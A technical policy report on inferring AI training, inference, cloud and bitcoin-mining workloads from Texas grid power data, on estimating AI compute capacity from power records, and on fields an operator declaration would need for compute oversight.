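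| Cloud computing | Follows the grid's daily rise and fall | Sites on the Texas grid |
| Cloud storage | Flatter than cloud computing | Sites on the Texas grid |
| AI training | Regular swings, and sudden drops when a job fails | Racks, and a cluster at a 150 MW data center |
| AI inference | Bursts that follow users' requests | GPUs |

### How each use draws power

A mining machine repeats the same calculation all day and earns nothing while it is off, so its owner runs it as much as possible. Meier and colleagues reproduce a chart covering Texas mines from January to July 2025, which ERCOT published that August in a presentation called *Data Center Inside ERCOT*. They conclude that mines' demand varies little under normal grid conditions. Weather has only a small effect because mines use so little power for cooling.

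Bitcoin mines usually run at a steady load, but they cut it when electricity costs more than the bitcoin it would produce. Some mines prefer to keep about 20% of their load running but can cut 95% if necessary. They take between 20 seconds and 20 minutes to go from almost no load to full load.

ERCOT compared all the conventional data centers it had labeled as cloud computing with all those it had labeled as cloud storage. Electricity use at the computing sites followed the daily pattern of demand on the whole grid, while use at the storage sites was steadier. Customers' working hours probably explain part of the daily pattern, and cooling may explain some too, since hot afternoons raise demand all over Texas. These findings describe each type as a group, so a single site could behave differently.

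Power use rises and falls in a regular pattern during training because thousands of chips work in step. Their demand rises while they compute predictions, dips while they measure the errors, rises again as they work backwards through the model, and falls as they adjust the parameters. The chips must also exchange results before the next step can begin. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPU can use close to its rated power while computing and close to its idle power during the exchange. For the paper, researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia recorded the power of H100 racks during a large training job. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one swing every five seconds to three swings per second. Depending on the size of the job, a swing can also take tens of seconds.

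These swings add up when one job occupies most of a site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single large training job could produce substantial power swings across an entire 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 GPUs. This is better evidence of what would be visible at a grid connection than readings from a few racks.

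A training site's demand also drops when a machine fails, because the other machines have to stop and wait for a restart. Meier and colleagues say that 30% to 50% of the active load can disappear within microseconds, and that such restarts can happen tens of times a day. The drop is probably slower outside the racks, because power supplies spread a sudden change in a chip's demand over as much as 50 milliseconds, according to the same report.

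Inference has no such shared rhythm. A GPU idles until requests arrive, then runs close to its peak power, and its power draw may then drop by 80% to 90% in under a second. At a large site, thousands of GPUs serve different users at different moments, so many bursts should cancel out. The site's total power use might then follow users' waking hours, much like that of a cloud computing site. This is a guess based on how GPUs behave, and Meier and colleagues warn that combining many racks can produce a different pattern at the grid connection.

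### What a 15-minute meter records

Suppose a training site alternates evenly between 70 MW and 100 MW, spending two seconds at each level. Over 15 minutes, it spends half the time, or 0.125 hours, at each. A mine next door draws a steady 85 MW. Their meters record:

- Training site: (70 MW × 0.125 h) + (100 MW × 0.125 h) = 21.25 MWh
- Mine: 85 MW × 0.25 h = 21.25 MWh

Both readings convert to an average of 85 MW. If the 15 minutes ended partway through a swing, the training site's average would change by at most about 0.03 MW, too little to notice. A longer series of readings doesn't help, because every interval averages out the swings in the same way.

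The readings can still show slower changes. A year of readings would show whether demand follows the working day and whether it collapses during price spikes. They might also show failed training jobs. If the training site lost 40% of its load for three minutes, its average for that metering interval would fall from 85 MW to about 78 MW.

One such dip is weak evidence of training, because a mine that lost 40% of its machines for three minutes would produce the same reading. Meier and colleagues report numerous events in which many Texas mines dropped off the grid together after a disturbance. Several dips a day, on days with no price spikes or grid faults, would be better evidence. Matching dips at two distant sites would be stronger evidence still, because companies sometimes split one training job across data centers, and a failure at one can pause work at the others.

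The faster readings that ERCOT uses to run the grid arrive at least every ten seconds. They would show failed jobs more clearly, but most power swings during training are too quick for them to capture. Following a regular swing takes more than two readings per cycle, so readings ten seconds apart can only follow swings that last longer than 20 seconds. Some very large jobs may have swings that slow. The swings in the H100 job that Choukse and colleagues measured were at least four times too fast.

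### Cutting power when electricity is expensive

Mines respond to electricity prices often enough for ERCOT to forecast their response. Butler's 2025 presentation describes a machine-learning system that predicts the demand of large flexible loads, most of which are mines, up to seven days ahead. From October to May, the mines' demand usually changes little during the day but can fall sharply around sunset, when solar output drops and prices may spike. From June to September, it can start falling earlier in the afternoon, as miners try to avoid the monthly peaks that determine their transmission charges.

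The pattern is not perfectly regular. Miners reduce their load less on summer days when they don't expect a monthly peak, and they sometimes guess wrong. Butler therefore tries to predict when the market expects the peak. An analyst who compared a site's meter readings only with the actual peaks could miss a mine that had cut its load on the wrong day.

Some mines also have a reason to keep running when mining loses money. Core Scientific reportedly kept mining partly to meet minimum power requirements. So although a site that cuts 90% of its load at almost every spike in power prices is very probably a mine, one that stays on could also be a mine with an unusual power contract.

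AI sites can also cut their load, at least on a small scale. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on 256 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. Most of the authors work for Emerald AI, whose software controlled the test. The jobs were a mix of training, inference and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose). The researchers sorted the jobs by how much slowdown users would accept, from none to a 50% loss of speed over three to six hours.

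On two days of high demand in May 2025, the software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours. It slowed chips, paused jobs and gave some jobs fewer GPUs, but left alone the jobs that could not be delayed. The cuts began and ended gradually, over 15 minutes. The team reports that all 33 of its experiments met their power targets without slowing any job beyond its limit.

The test shows that price response is not unique to mines, but it is weaker evidence about how a large AI campus would behave. At 400 watts each, the 256 GPUs could use only about 100 kW, and the team measured power at the GPUs, so the results leave out cooling and the rest of the building. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), by researchers at Emerald AI, Nvidia and other organizations, reports both rapid and sustained cuts in power use on a cluster of similar size (130 kW).

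For now, how much a site cuts its power use may be a better clue than when it does so. A 25% cut is much smaller than the 80% to 95% that mines can manage, and an AI operator has less reason to cut more because computing earns far more than demand response pays. But a company training AI models could pause every job in an emergency, and its metered power use would then fall as much as a mine's.

The winter storm of January 2026 provides some evidence, though it is thin. ERCOT's chairman, Bill Flores, said that some Texas data centers and cryptocurrency miners voluntarily reduced their power use during the storm. Energy Connects' *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026) does not report how many megawatts either group cut or whether the data centers ran AI. Flores suggested that the companies acted partly to protect their reputations, since none of them would want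 to be running at full power while a school lost its electricity. A cut during a storm may therefore reveal nothing about how a site responds to ordinary price spikes.

A data center can also switch to its own generators and stop drawing power from the grid while its computers keep running. Butler's 2026 presentation describes a system that ERCOT is building to order cuts at large sites when supplies are tight. Later versions will cover sites whose backup generators can meet at least half of their demand. An AI campus that followed such an order could look like a mine shutting down, even if all its chips were still running.

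### Measurements within a second

An instrument that records power many times a second could detect the rise and fall in power use as the chips go through each training step together. The strongest sign of training would be a regular swing that continued for days and stopped whenever a job failed. Mining machines should not produce this swing, because each one works independently and never waits for the others. Inference and ordinary cloud work also lack a shared step.

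Electrical equipment can also produce oscillations of its own. One company in the survey by Meier and colleagues ran its servers at full load and then idled them all together. At high load, its 40 battery units began to oscillate, at a point that depended on the wiring that fed them. The company stopped the oscillation by disconnecting one pair of units and later corrected it by adjusting the units' controls. Because the power equipment caused the oscillation, a similar one at another site would not show what the computers there were doing.

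A much larger case in Texas is also hard to interpret. ERCOT (2025) lists a 23-hertz event, between July and October 2024, among real examples of large loads whose power oscillated. Yazdanpanah (2025) shows a recording of what appears to be the same problem, with power swinging by about 50 MW at about 23 hertz, but only speculates about the cause. The frequency is well above the 0.2 to 3 hertz that Choukse and colleagues found in AI training. Yazdanpanah also puts mines first on ERCOT's list of loads that need better computer models, followed by battery backup and cooling systems. Treating every fast oscillation as AI training would therefore lead to mistakes.

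Suitable recorders exist, but many sites lack them or have not set them up for this purpose. Zhang and Rose (2026) write in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* that the triggers on existing fault recorders in Texas may not respond to a steady oscillation, so the recorders may not save the data. They also write that phasor measurement units, another type of instrument, may need to take more than 30 samples per second.

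Thirty samples a second are enough to follow swings of up to 15 hertz. That rate easily covers the main rhythm of training, though it would have missed the 23-hertz oscillation. ERCOT wants faster instruments mainly to protect generators. Installing ordinary instruments at more sites and keeping the data would already help in recognizing training.

A national rule might do that. NERC's August draft, which Meier presented, would require fault recorders and continuous disturbance recorders on the high-voltage side of the main transformer at large computing sites. The transformer's owner would have to supply the data on request, and officials could in principle use it to check an operator's declaration. The version that NERC sent to FERC in November may differ, and FERC has not yet approved it.

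### How operators smooth the swings

Data-center companies have their own reasons to remove the swings, which can damage their electrical equipment as well as the grid. They have three main ways to do so.

One method is software that gives the chips pointless work whenever the real job pauses. It is fairly quick to introduce because it needs no new hardware. Meta's version, which Ardestani and colleagues describe, runs continuously in the background and reduces its activity when it detects that the training job needs the chip. It can use nearly 800 watts per GPU. On a training cluster spanning a whole data-center region, it removed the training pulses completely and slowed the job by less than 3%. Microsoft's version, called Firefly, slowed the main job by less than 5% but needed a considerable share of the servers' CPU capacity to check power readings every millisecond.

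Newer GPUs can do something similar in hardware. On Nvidia's GB200, the operator can set a minimum power level and limit how quickly the chip's demand rises or falls. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of rated power, using the swings they had recorded on the H100 racks. This raised energy use by 10.5%. Brief peaks can still reach 110%, so power can still vary by about a fifth of the chip's rating.

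The third method is to store energy close to the computers. Capacitors or batteries charge while the chips wait and discharge while the chips compute, so the grid supplies nearly constant power. Capacitors suit the fastest swings because they can charge and discharge millions of times, whereas batteries wear out sooner but hold more energy. Choukse and colleagues favor putting storage in each rack and having the GPUs smooth the slow rise and fall in power at the start and end of a job. Their storage results come from a simulation.

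*Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes smoothing power use by starting training jobs a few seconds apart, so that the peaks of one partly fill the dips of another. This needs no new equipment but works only if a site runs several jobs. *EasyRider* (2026) and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) also address power swings from training at the scale of a whole data center.

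The smoothing methods leave different traces. At the site that alternates between 70 and 100 MW, software that raised each dip to 95 MW would reduce the swing to 5 MW and increase the average from 85 to 97.5 MW. Perfect storage would produce a flat 85 MW, ignoring losses, and nobody could distinguish the site from the mine next door, even with the fastest recorder at the grid connection.

Smoothing power use would also be an easy way to hide a training run. Meta's engineers turn smoothing on with a single software setting, and a company hiding its training would probably accept a 3% loss of speed. Honest companies smooth their power use too, so a flat load is not suspicious in itself.

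### ERCOT's proposed limit on power swings

ERCOT wants to limit the swings because they could damage power plants. A generator and its turbines share a long shaft, which can twist back and forth at certain natural frequencies. If a nearby load swings at one of those frequencies, each swing adds to the twisting. Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration*, warn that unrestricted variation could cause "catastrophic generator damage".

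Under a February proposal, a Large Computational Load, the ERCOT category that includes both mines and AI sites, could not vary by more than 10 MW within any five seconds. On June 19, *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) specified that the limit would apply to variation between 0.1 and 55 hertz. The 30 MW swing at the site that alternates between 70 and 100 MW would be three times the limit.

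The wording sets the same 10 MW limit for sites of every size. That is 10% of the load at a 100 MW site but only 2% at a 500 MW site, so the largest training campuses would have to smooth their power the most. Choukse and colleagues use the same figure in an example and conclude that the smoothing built into current GPUs could not keep a 100 MW training job's power swings within 10 MW. Operators would also need software or energy storage.

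The proposal would make training easier to recognize from power data in one way and harder in others. ERCOT would need better recorders to enforce the limit, and the range it wants to measure includes the entire 0.2 to 3 hertz band where Choukse and colleagues found most of the variation. But operators would comply by reducing that variation. The June wording also has no exception for a failed job, so operators might have to let power fall gradually after a failure, which would remove another clue.

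Some evidence could survive. A 5 MW swing is small at a 200 MW site, but it might still stand out in a long recording because it repeats regularly. Sites that repeatedly broke the limit would attract ERCOT's attention, and engineers would then have to find the cause.

The limit was still a proposal on June 19, 2026, when Zhang and Rose were asking companies for comments. In April they had planned to submit a formal rule change by the end of June. The ride-through rules that took effect on August 1 are separate, and ERCOT's summary of them covers only frequency and voltage.

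### Recognizing an unknown site

These studies describe the power use of known workloads, and none measured how often an outsider could correctly identify an unknown one. ERCOT already knew the type of each site whose demand it described in its 2025 presentation, and Choukse and colleagues knew that their racks were training a model. In Phoenix, the researchers studied each job in advance, and their simulator then predicted the cluster's power with a typical error of 4.5%. Inferring the jobs from the power is harder because different jobs can use the same amount of power.

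A fair test would train a program on power recordings from some sites and then try it on others. Otherwise, the program might learn to recognize one building's cooling system. The test would also need to include training runs with smoothed power use, several generations of chips, and campuses with more than one use. ERCOT has some of the data for this, because it receives frequent power readings from large sites and its demand-response list separates AI, cloud computing and mining. But the list puts AI training and inference under one label, so that label can't be used to test whether a program can tell them apart.

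Even a good program could flag many sites wrongly if training sites are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 100 large sites train AI models, and that a program identifies nine of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 90 sites, nine of the 18 flagged sites would have no training run. A regulator could reasonably use such a program to choose which sites to ask about, but not to determine what they are running.

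### Mixed sites

Many converted mines will run mining and AI side by side for a time, so their patterns of electricity use will overlap. For example, a campus might have a steady 100 MW mine and an AI hall that alternates between 70 and 100 MW. A meter at the edge of the campus would record an average of 185 MW. A fast recorder would show swings between 170 and 200 MW, which would suggest some training was going on.

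The size of the swings would not reveal the size of the training cluster. A 100 MW cluster whose power varies by 30% produces a 30 MW swing, and so does a 150 MW cluster whose operator has smoothed the variation to 20%. With enough energy storage, the AI hall would show no visible swing.

Price spikes might be more useful for estimating how much of the campus is a mine. If the mine cut 90% of its load during a spike, the campus average would fall from 185 to 95 MW. An analyst who knew that mines typically cut about that much could divide the 90 MW drop by 0.9 and correctly estimate 100 MW of mining. The 15-minute readings would be the same whether the other 85 MW went to training, inference or cloud servers.

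This estimate fails if the AI tenant responds to the same price spike. If the tenant also cut its power by 25%, as in Phoenix, the campus's demand would drop by another 21 MW, and the same calculation would give about 124 MW of mining, almost a quarter too much. If a minimum-power contract kept the mine running, the analyst might find no mining at all.

During a conversion, the analyst could repeat the calculation at every price spike. The cuts should shrink as the owner removes mining machines, even if the campus's total demand stays the same. But if the AI tenant joined a demand-response program halfway through, the cuts might stop shrinking, and the campus would still appear to be mining after the owner had removed the last mining machines.

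## How far wrong can an estimate of AI capacity from power records be?

An estimate for a single site can be completely wrong, because a 300 MW connection may supply AI chips with the computing capacity of about 190,000 Nvidia H100s, or no AI chips at all. If an analyst knows that the whole site is a working AI data center, the highest plausible estimate is still about five times the lowest.

### The formula

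AI capacity = contracted power × fraction drawn × share used for AI ÷ PUE × H100-equivalents per MW of IT power

Contracted power is the figure most likely to appear in a public record, and operators tend to set it high. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models an operator that adds up the maximum demand of every server, allows for cooling in nearly the worst conditions of the year, and adds 5% in case components fail.

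The fraction drawn is therefore usually below 1. In July 2026, large Texas sites approved to draw a total of 9,456 MW had individual peaks that added up to 4,370 MW, or 46%, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview (July 2026)*. Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, examined meter data from 54 Texas data centers and mines. Among those with at least four and a half years of records, peak demand leveled off at 40% to 50% of the authorized connection after about two years.

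Sites that old predate most AI halls, and a finished AI site may use a much larger share of its grid connection. Denton's 262 MW of IT power would require 314 MW from the grid at a PUE of 1.2 (80% of its 394 MW connection), or 367 MW at a PUE of 1.4 (93%).

Peak demand is the right basis for estimating how many chips a site has installed. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. An analyst who used average demand would miss 20% to 40% of the chips.

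The share used for AI can be anything from 0 to 1, while PUE varies much less. Unless there is better evidence, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a "peak PUE", the ratio at full capacity, of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

### Computing per megawatt

The last factor depends on the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Denton has 253,000 H100-equivalents on 262 MW of IT power, or about 966 per megawatt. This ratio has barely changed since December 2025 while the site grew fourfold, so Epoch AI probably calculated the computing capacity from the power rather than measuring the ratio. When it doesn't know a site's hardware, it usually infers the chip type from what the owner has been buying, then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of server and network power.

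The same method gives a lower figure for the older H100. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, which gives 1,274 watts per chip, or 785 chips per megawatt. Elsewhere, Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which would reduce this to about 690 chips. Denton's newer chips, which Epoch AI believes are Nvidia B200s, therefore provide about 1.4 times as much computing per megawatt as H100s.

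Other sources give more H100s per megawatt. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* uses a maximum of 8.5 kW for a server with eight GPUs, or 941 GPUs per megawatt. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) gives 3.52 kW for a server with four, or 1,136 per megawatt, but the 3.52 kW includes only the GPUs and the two CPUs. An analyst who combined figures from different sources could easily count the network equipment twice or leave it out.

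Epoch AI's estimates for other large sites show how much the ratio varies in practice.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| CoreWeave Denton, Texas | 262 MW | 253,000 | 966 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |

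The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt will rise as companies install newer chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt.

### A 300 MW connection

Suppose a site has 300 MW of contracted power, draws 80% of it at its peak, and has a PUE of 1.2. These values fit Denton (394 × 0.8 ÷ 1.2 = 263 MW of IT power), although 93% and 1.4 would fit about as well. The site draws 240 MW, of which 200 MW reaches its computers. At 966 H100-equivalents per megawatt, its AI capacity depends on what those computers are:

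| Use of the site | AI share | IT power for AI | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mining | 0% | 0 MW | 0 |
| Half converted | 50% | 100 MW | 96,600 |
| Fully converted | 100% | 200 MW | 193,200 |
| Conventional cloud | 0% to 5% | 0 to 10 MW | 0 to 9,660 |

The 5% for conventional cloud is illustrative, and is above zero because ordinary data centers contain some GPUs. An analyst who multiplied 300 MW by 966 would get 289,800 in all four cases. That is 1.5 times the correct figure for the fully converted site and three times the correct figure for the half-converted one, while the correct figure for the mine is zero.

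Dividing the site's power by a chip's rated power would give a worse estimate. Epoch AI calculates that a data center with Nvidia's GB200 systems needs 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs use. That figure is the product of three factors: 1.53 for the other parts of the servers, 1.14 for other computing equipment, and 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses.

The next table starts from the half-converted site and changes one factor at a time.

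| Factor | Range | Lowest result | Highest result | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 0% to 100% | 0 | 193,200 | No limit |
| Fraction drawn | 45% to 93% | 54,300 | 112,300 | 2.1 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 690 to 1,240 | 69,000 | 124,000 | 1.8 |
| PUE | 1.56 to 1.09 | 74,300 | 106,300 | 1.4 |

The AI share matters most because it can be zero and a meter reading doesn't reveal it. The fraction drawn can also be zero, at a site that has a connection but no computers yet, but a meter reading would show that.

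If all three of the other factors were wrong in the same direction, the estimate for the fully converted site could be anywhere from about 60,000 to 317,000 H100-equivalents. The errors would usually partly cancel out, and better evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, but it makes those estimates for sites it has already identified as AI data centers.

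### Ninety days of training

Regulators who set limits on AI training usually count total arithmetic operations. Epoch AI rates one H100-equivalent at 1.979 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. Suppose the fully converted site spends 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) on one training run at 35% of its theoretical maximum speed, though this percentage varies between actual runs.

193,200 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.35 ≈ 1.0 × 10^27 operations

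Training with 16-bit numbers would roughly halve the total.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Act's obligations for such models began to apply in August 2025. The fully converted site would pass that threshold in about 21 hours. In 90 days, it would reach 100 times the threshold, or about 10^27 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare draft agreements, four of which would ban training runs above a limit. Those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, so the site would reach about the highest of them in 90 days.

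At the same 35% utilization, about 1,860 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the fully converted site's capacity, could perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. A campus that used 98% of its power for mining could therefore still train a model above the EU threshold. If an estimate of a large AI site's size is off by a factor of two or three, that hardly changes whether the site appears able to cross the threshold, but mistaking 2% AI use for none does.

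### Overestimates and underestimates

Most of the likely mistakes make AI capacity look too large. An analyst could make several of them with Core Scientific's accounts for March 31, 2026, which report four measures of the company's power. The last column below shows what the analyst would get by treating each measure as IT power already used for AI.

| Measure | Power | H100-equivalents at 966 per MW |
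|---|---|---|
| Gross power under utility agreements | 1,860 MW | 1.8 million |
| Power that customers' computers could eventually use | 1,275 MW | 1.2 million |
| Power leased to customers | 590 MW | 570,000 |
| Billable power | 225 MW | 217,000 |

The first gap, a factor of about 1.5, comes from counting gross power as IT power. The ratio is about the same at the company's planned site in Hunt County, Texas, with about 430 MW gross and 285 MW to lease, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Across the 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks, total facility power is 19.6 GW and IT power is 15.1 GW, a ratio of 1.3.

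The second gap is capacity that had no AI customer in March, including mines that the company had not yet converted. The third is capacity that CoreWeave had leased but was not yet paying for, and this gap had mostly closed by November. Together, the three gaps make the largest figure more than eight times the smallest.

Counting planned power as running power produces much larger errors across a whole state. In April, ERCOT (2026) had requests from large sites totaling 445.8 GW by 2033, but had observed only 5.9 GW in use, or 1.3% of that total.

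ERCOT's *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025 2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) cut all new data-center demand to 49.8% of the requested amount, because data centers due to open from 2022 to 2024 had reached only that share. It also assumed a 180-day delay for every large site. ERCOT's preliminary 2026 forecast, based on figures from utilities, put peak demand at 367,790 MW in 2032, four times the state's record of 91,134 MW, set in July. ERCOT (2026) proposed correcting this forecast either by applying the success rate of computing projects that were due to start drawing power by March 1, 2026, or by using the forecast from its Batch Zero studies.

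The opposite mistake is to count AI as mining. An analyst who still had Denton listed as a mine in July 2026 would have missed about 253,000 H100-equivalents. This error is probably rarer than mistaking a mine for an AI site, which would waste an inspection visit. But it is more serious for anyone looking for undeclared training, because inspectors may never visit an AI site they believe is a mine.

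### State and national totals

Some errors shrink when an analyst adds up many sites, because the same assumed PUE or chip type may make the estimate too high for one site and too low for another. An average AI share can also give a good total while being wrong for every site. Suppose a state has ten sites like the 300 MW example, five of them mines and five fully converted. An analyst who assumed that each was half AI would get the correct total of 966,000 H100-equivalents, but the estimate for each site would be off by 96,600.

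In Texas, the error from counting mines as AI data centers should shrink. Rosenberg and colleagues put mining at 51% of the combined peak demand of data centers and mines in 2025, and forecast 23% in 2035, partly because miners are converting their sites. Counting all of that demand as AI would have overstated AI demand by at least a factor of two in 2025. In 2035, mining alone would inflate the estimate by a factor of about 1.3.

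If an analyst removed every mine from the total, it would still include conventional cloud computing. Of the 54 sites that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, 28 were large cloud data centers and six were large AI data centers. The sample may not represent the whole state, but it suggests that the remaining total would still overestimate AI capacity. Cloud computing could eventually cause a larger error than mining.

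Mines probably affect wider totals less than they used to. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed over 10 GW. The American mines in the federal count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite had an estimated capacity of 10.3 GW, so counting them as AI would have roughly doubled the world total.

By December 3, Epoch AI's catalogue covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the remaining sites are as efficient as the catalogued ones, all AI data centers together would need about 43 GW, including cooling, and the same mistake would add about a quarter. The 90% range for the catalogue's share is 30% to 79%, so the mistake could add from 16% to 41%. The January figure may also leave out cooling, which would exaggerate the change.

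### Power as an upper bound

These errors don't make power records useless, because a site cannot run more chips than it can power. An analyst can calculate a maximum by assuming that the site uses its whole connection for AI, with efficient cooling and the best computing per megawatt in the table of large sites:

300 MW ÷ 1.09 × 1,240 ≈ 341,000 H100-equivalents

The same calculation for Denton gives about 448,000, 1.8 times Epoch AI's estimate for the site in July 2026. The maximum is therefore fairly informative for a fully converted site. For a mine, it shows how much AI capacity the connection could support after conversion.

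The maximum can also rule out some training runs. Even with its chips running at full theoretical speed, a site would need about 65,000 H100-equivalents to complete 10^27 operations in 90 days. With the same cooling and chips, that takes about 57 MW, so a register of all sites with at least 50 MW should include any single site that could do it. The EU threshold is 100 times lower. A site with a connection of about 0.6 MW could reach it, so a register of large sites would miss many sites that could do such a run.

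Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Inspectors would also have to consider mines, smelters, paper mills and other sites with steady demand, but the list would still be short enough to check. A cluster of about 100 H100s draws only 0.1 MW, so it would be hidden among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

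The upper bound holds only if the record includes any power supplied behind the meter. Core Scientific plans to use such power for part of its Muskogee expansion, according to MarketBeat (2026). A company could also split a training run across several smaller sites or extend it beyond 90 days.

Newer chips raise the maximum even if the connection stays the same. At the 2,290 H100-equivalents per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, the 90-day run of 10^27 operations would need only about 31 MW. A register that still listed only sites of 50 MW or more could then miss a site capable of that run.

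## What would an operator have to declare, and how could it be checked?

A power record sets an upper limit on a site's AI capacity, but only the companies at the site know its actual capacity. The operator would file a declaration with a public registry, stating what the site contains and does. The declaration would need roughly the eight fields below to distinguish between mining, conventional computing, training and inference. No existing or proposed scheme has all of them, and the host of a rented site could fill in only about half.

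| Field | Question it settles | Who knows | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power for mining, conventional computing and AI | How much of the power can run AI | Host; tenant for the AI part | Separate meters, satellite images, mining output |
| Accelerator types and counts | How much AI computing that power supports | Tenant | Sales records, inspection |
| Energization date of each building | Whether capacity is planned or real | Host | Satellite images, permits, company filings |
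| Links between halls | Whether the site has one cluster or several | Tenant | Inspection |
| Chip owner, tenant and main user | Who can answer the other questions | Host and tenant | Leases, company filings |
| Meters and grid identifiers | Which electricity records belong to the site | Host | Utility records |
| Use over the past quarter | Training or inference | Main user | Job logs, power recordings |
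| Changes since the last declaration | Whether the entry is still true | Whoever made the change | New images, meter readings |

### Power, buildings and meters

The most valuable field is how IT power is split between uses, because the AI share is the largest source of error in an estimate. A host can usually give the mining figure, since it often owns the mining machines. Core Scientific's accounts list the power costs of mining and colocation separately, so the company must have some way of dividing the bill.

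A host would find it harder to separate AI from conventional computing. It may deliver 40 MW to a hall without knowing what is in the racks, so the tenant would have to report the equipment. The form would also need a rule for borderline equipment, which could simply count a server as AI if it contains accelerators and divide shared storage and network equipment in proportion. Texas regulators turned down even Satoshi Energy's simpler request to separate mining from everything else.

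Declaring when the host switched on each building's power would keep planned halls out of the total. It would be better to also declare when the host handed the hall to the tenant. A single "online" date wouldn't show how much capacity had power but had not yet been handed over, which was about 150 MW at Core Scientific's sites in March 2026.

An operator should list the site's meters so that the declaration can be matched to the utility's records. Texas already asks for the site's electric service identifier in its mining registry, and a regulator with access to meter data could use it to find the site's readings. The operator should also state which buildings each meter covers and list any generators on the customer's side of the meter. Without these details, a regulator couldn't tell whether a reading covered one hall or a whole campus, or how much power the site generated itself.

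### Chips and the links between them

A tenant's inventory of accelerators, by type and count, would let analysts calculate computing capacity from the actual hardware instead of assuming a number of H100-equivalents per megawatt. It would also show whether the chips came from Nvidia or AMD, which Core Scientific's power contracts don't reveal.

These hardware fields distinguish mining from AI well, because a site without accelerators has no AI capacity, however much power it draws. An owner who uses a warehouse of GPUs to mine another cryptocurrency would have to declare them. But even a perfect inventory can't distinguish training from inference, because both run on the same accelerators.

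An inventory doesn't show whether the chips can work together, either. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, and says they "may or may not be networked together", so its total for a site may cover one large cluster or several smaller ones.

A reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 treats machines as one cluster if they are "transitively connected" by data-center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second (Federal Register, 2024). So if machine A connects to B, and B to C, all three belong to one cluster even if A and C have no direct link. Under a literal reading, a single 400-gigabit link between two halls could make them one cluster. An operator's declaration could use the same definition and list the speed of each link, so that regulators could apply a different limit later.

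The tenant knows the network because it needs one to run large jobs. Satellite images don't show links inside buildings or underground, so checking the declared network would require inspecting the network equipment.

### Which company declares what

Hosts often say, correctly, that they don't know what their tenants are computing, which is a good reason to divide the form between companies. At Denton, Core Scientific would declare the buildings, the delivered power and the meters, and name CoreWeave. CoreWeave would declare the chips and links, and name its main customer. That customer would declare what it used the chips for. Each company would sign only for its own part, so it would be clear which company had left out an answer. A miner that owns its site and all its machines would complete the whole form.

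Commerce's proposal divides responsibility in a similar way. Companies that acquire, develop or possess a large cluster would have one reporting duty, and companies that carry out large training runs would have another. At Denton, the first would apply to CoreWeave and the second to any customer that trained a large enough model. Core Scientific would have nothing to report unless it owned the chips.

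American export controls are also starting to address who uses data centers, though for sites abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under arms embargoes. According to *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*, a summary by the news aggregator V³ Aware, the new rules require end users to be identified at overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. If foreign hosts can find out who uses their computers, American hosts probably can too.

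### Declaring training and inference

To separate training from inference, the main user would have to describe its work over a period, such as the past quarter, because an answer for a single day would soon be out of date. The user could report how many accelerator-hours went to training, inference and other work, and how many were idle.

Those totals still leave out something important. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 216 million H100-equivalent hours in 90 days. Commerce's proposal would have required reports of training runs above 10^26 operations. At 35% of the chips' theoretical speed, such a run takes about 40 million hours:

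10^26 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 40 million

If the user reported that 20% of the quarter's chip-hours, or 43 million, went to training, that could mean one run above the threshold or thousands of small experiments. The form should therefore also include the largest single job, with its dates, number of chips and total operations.

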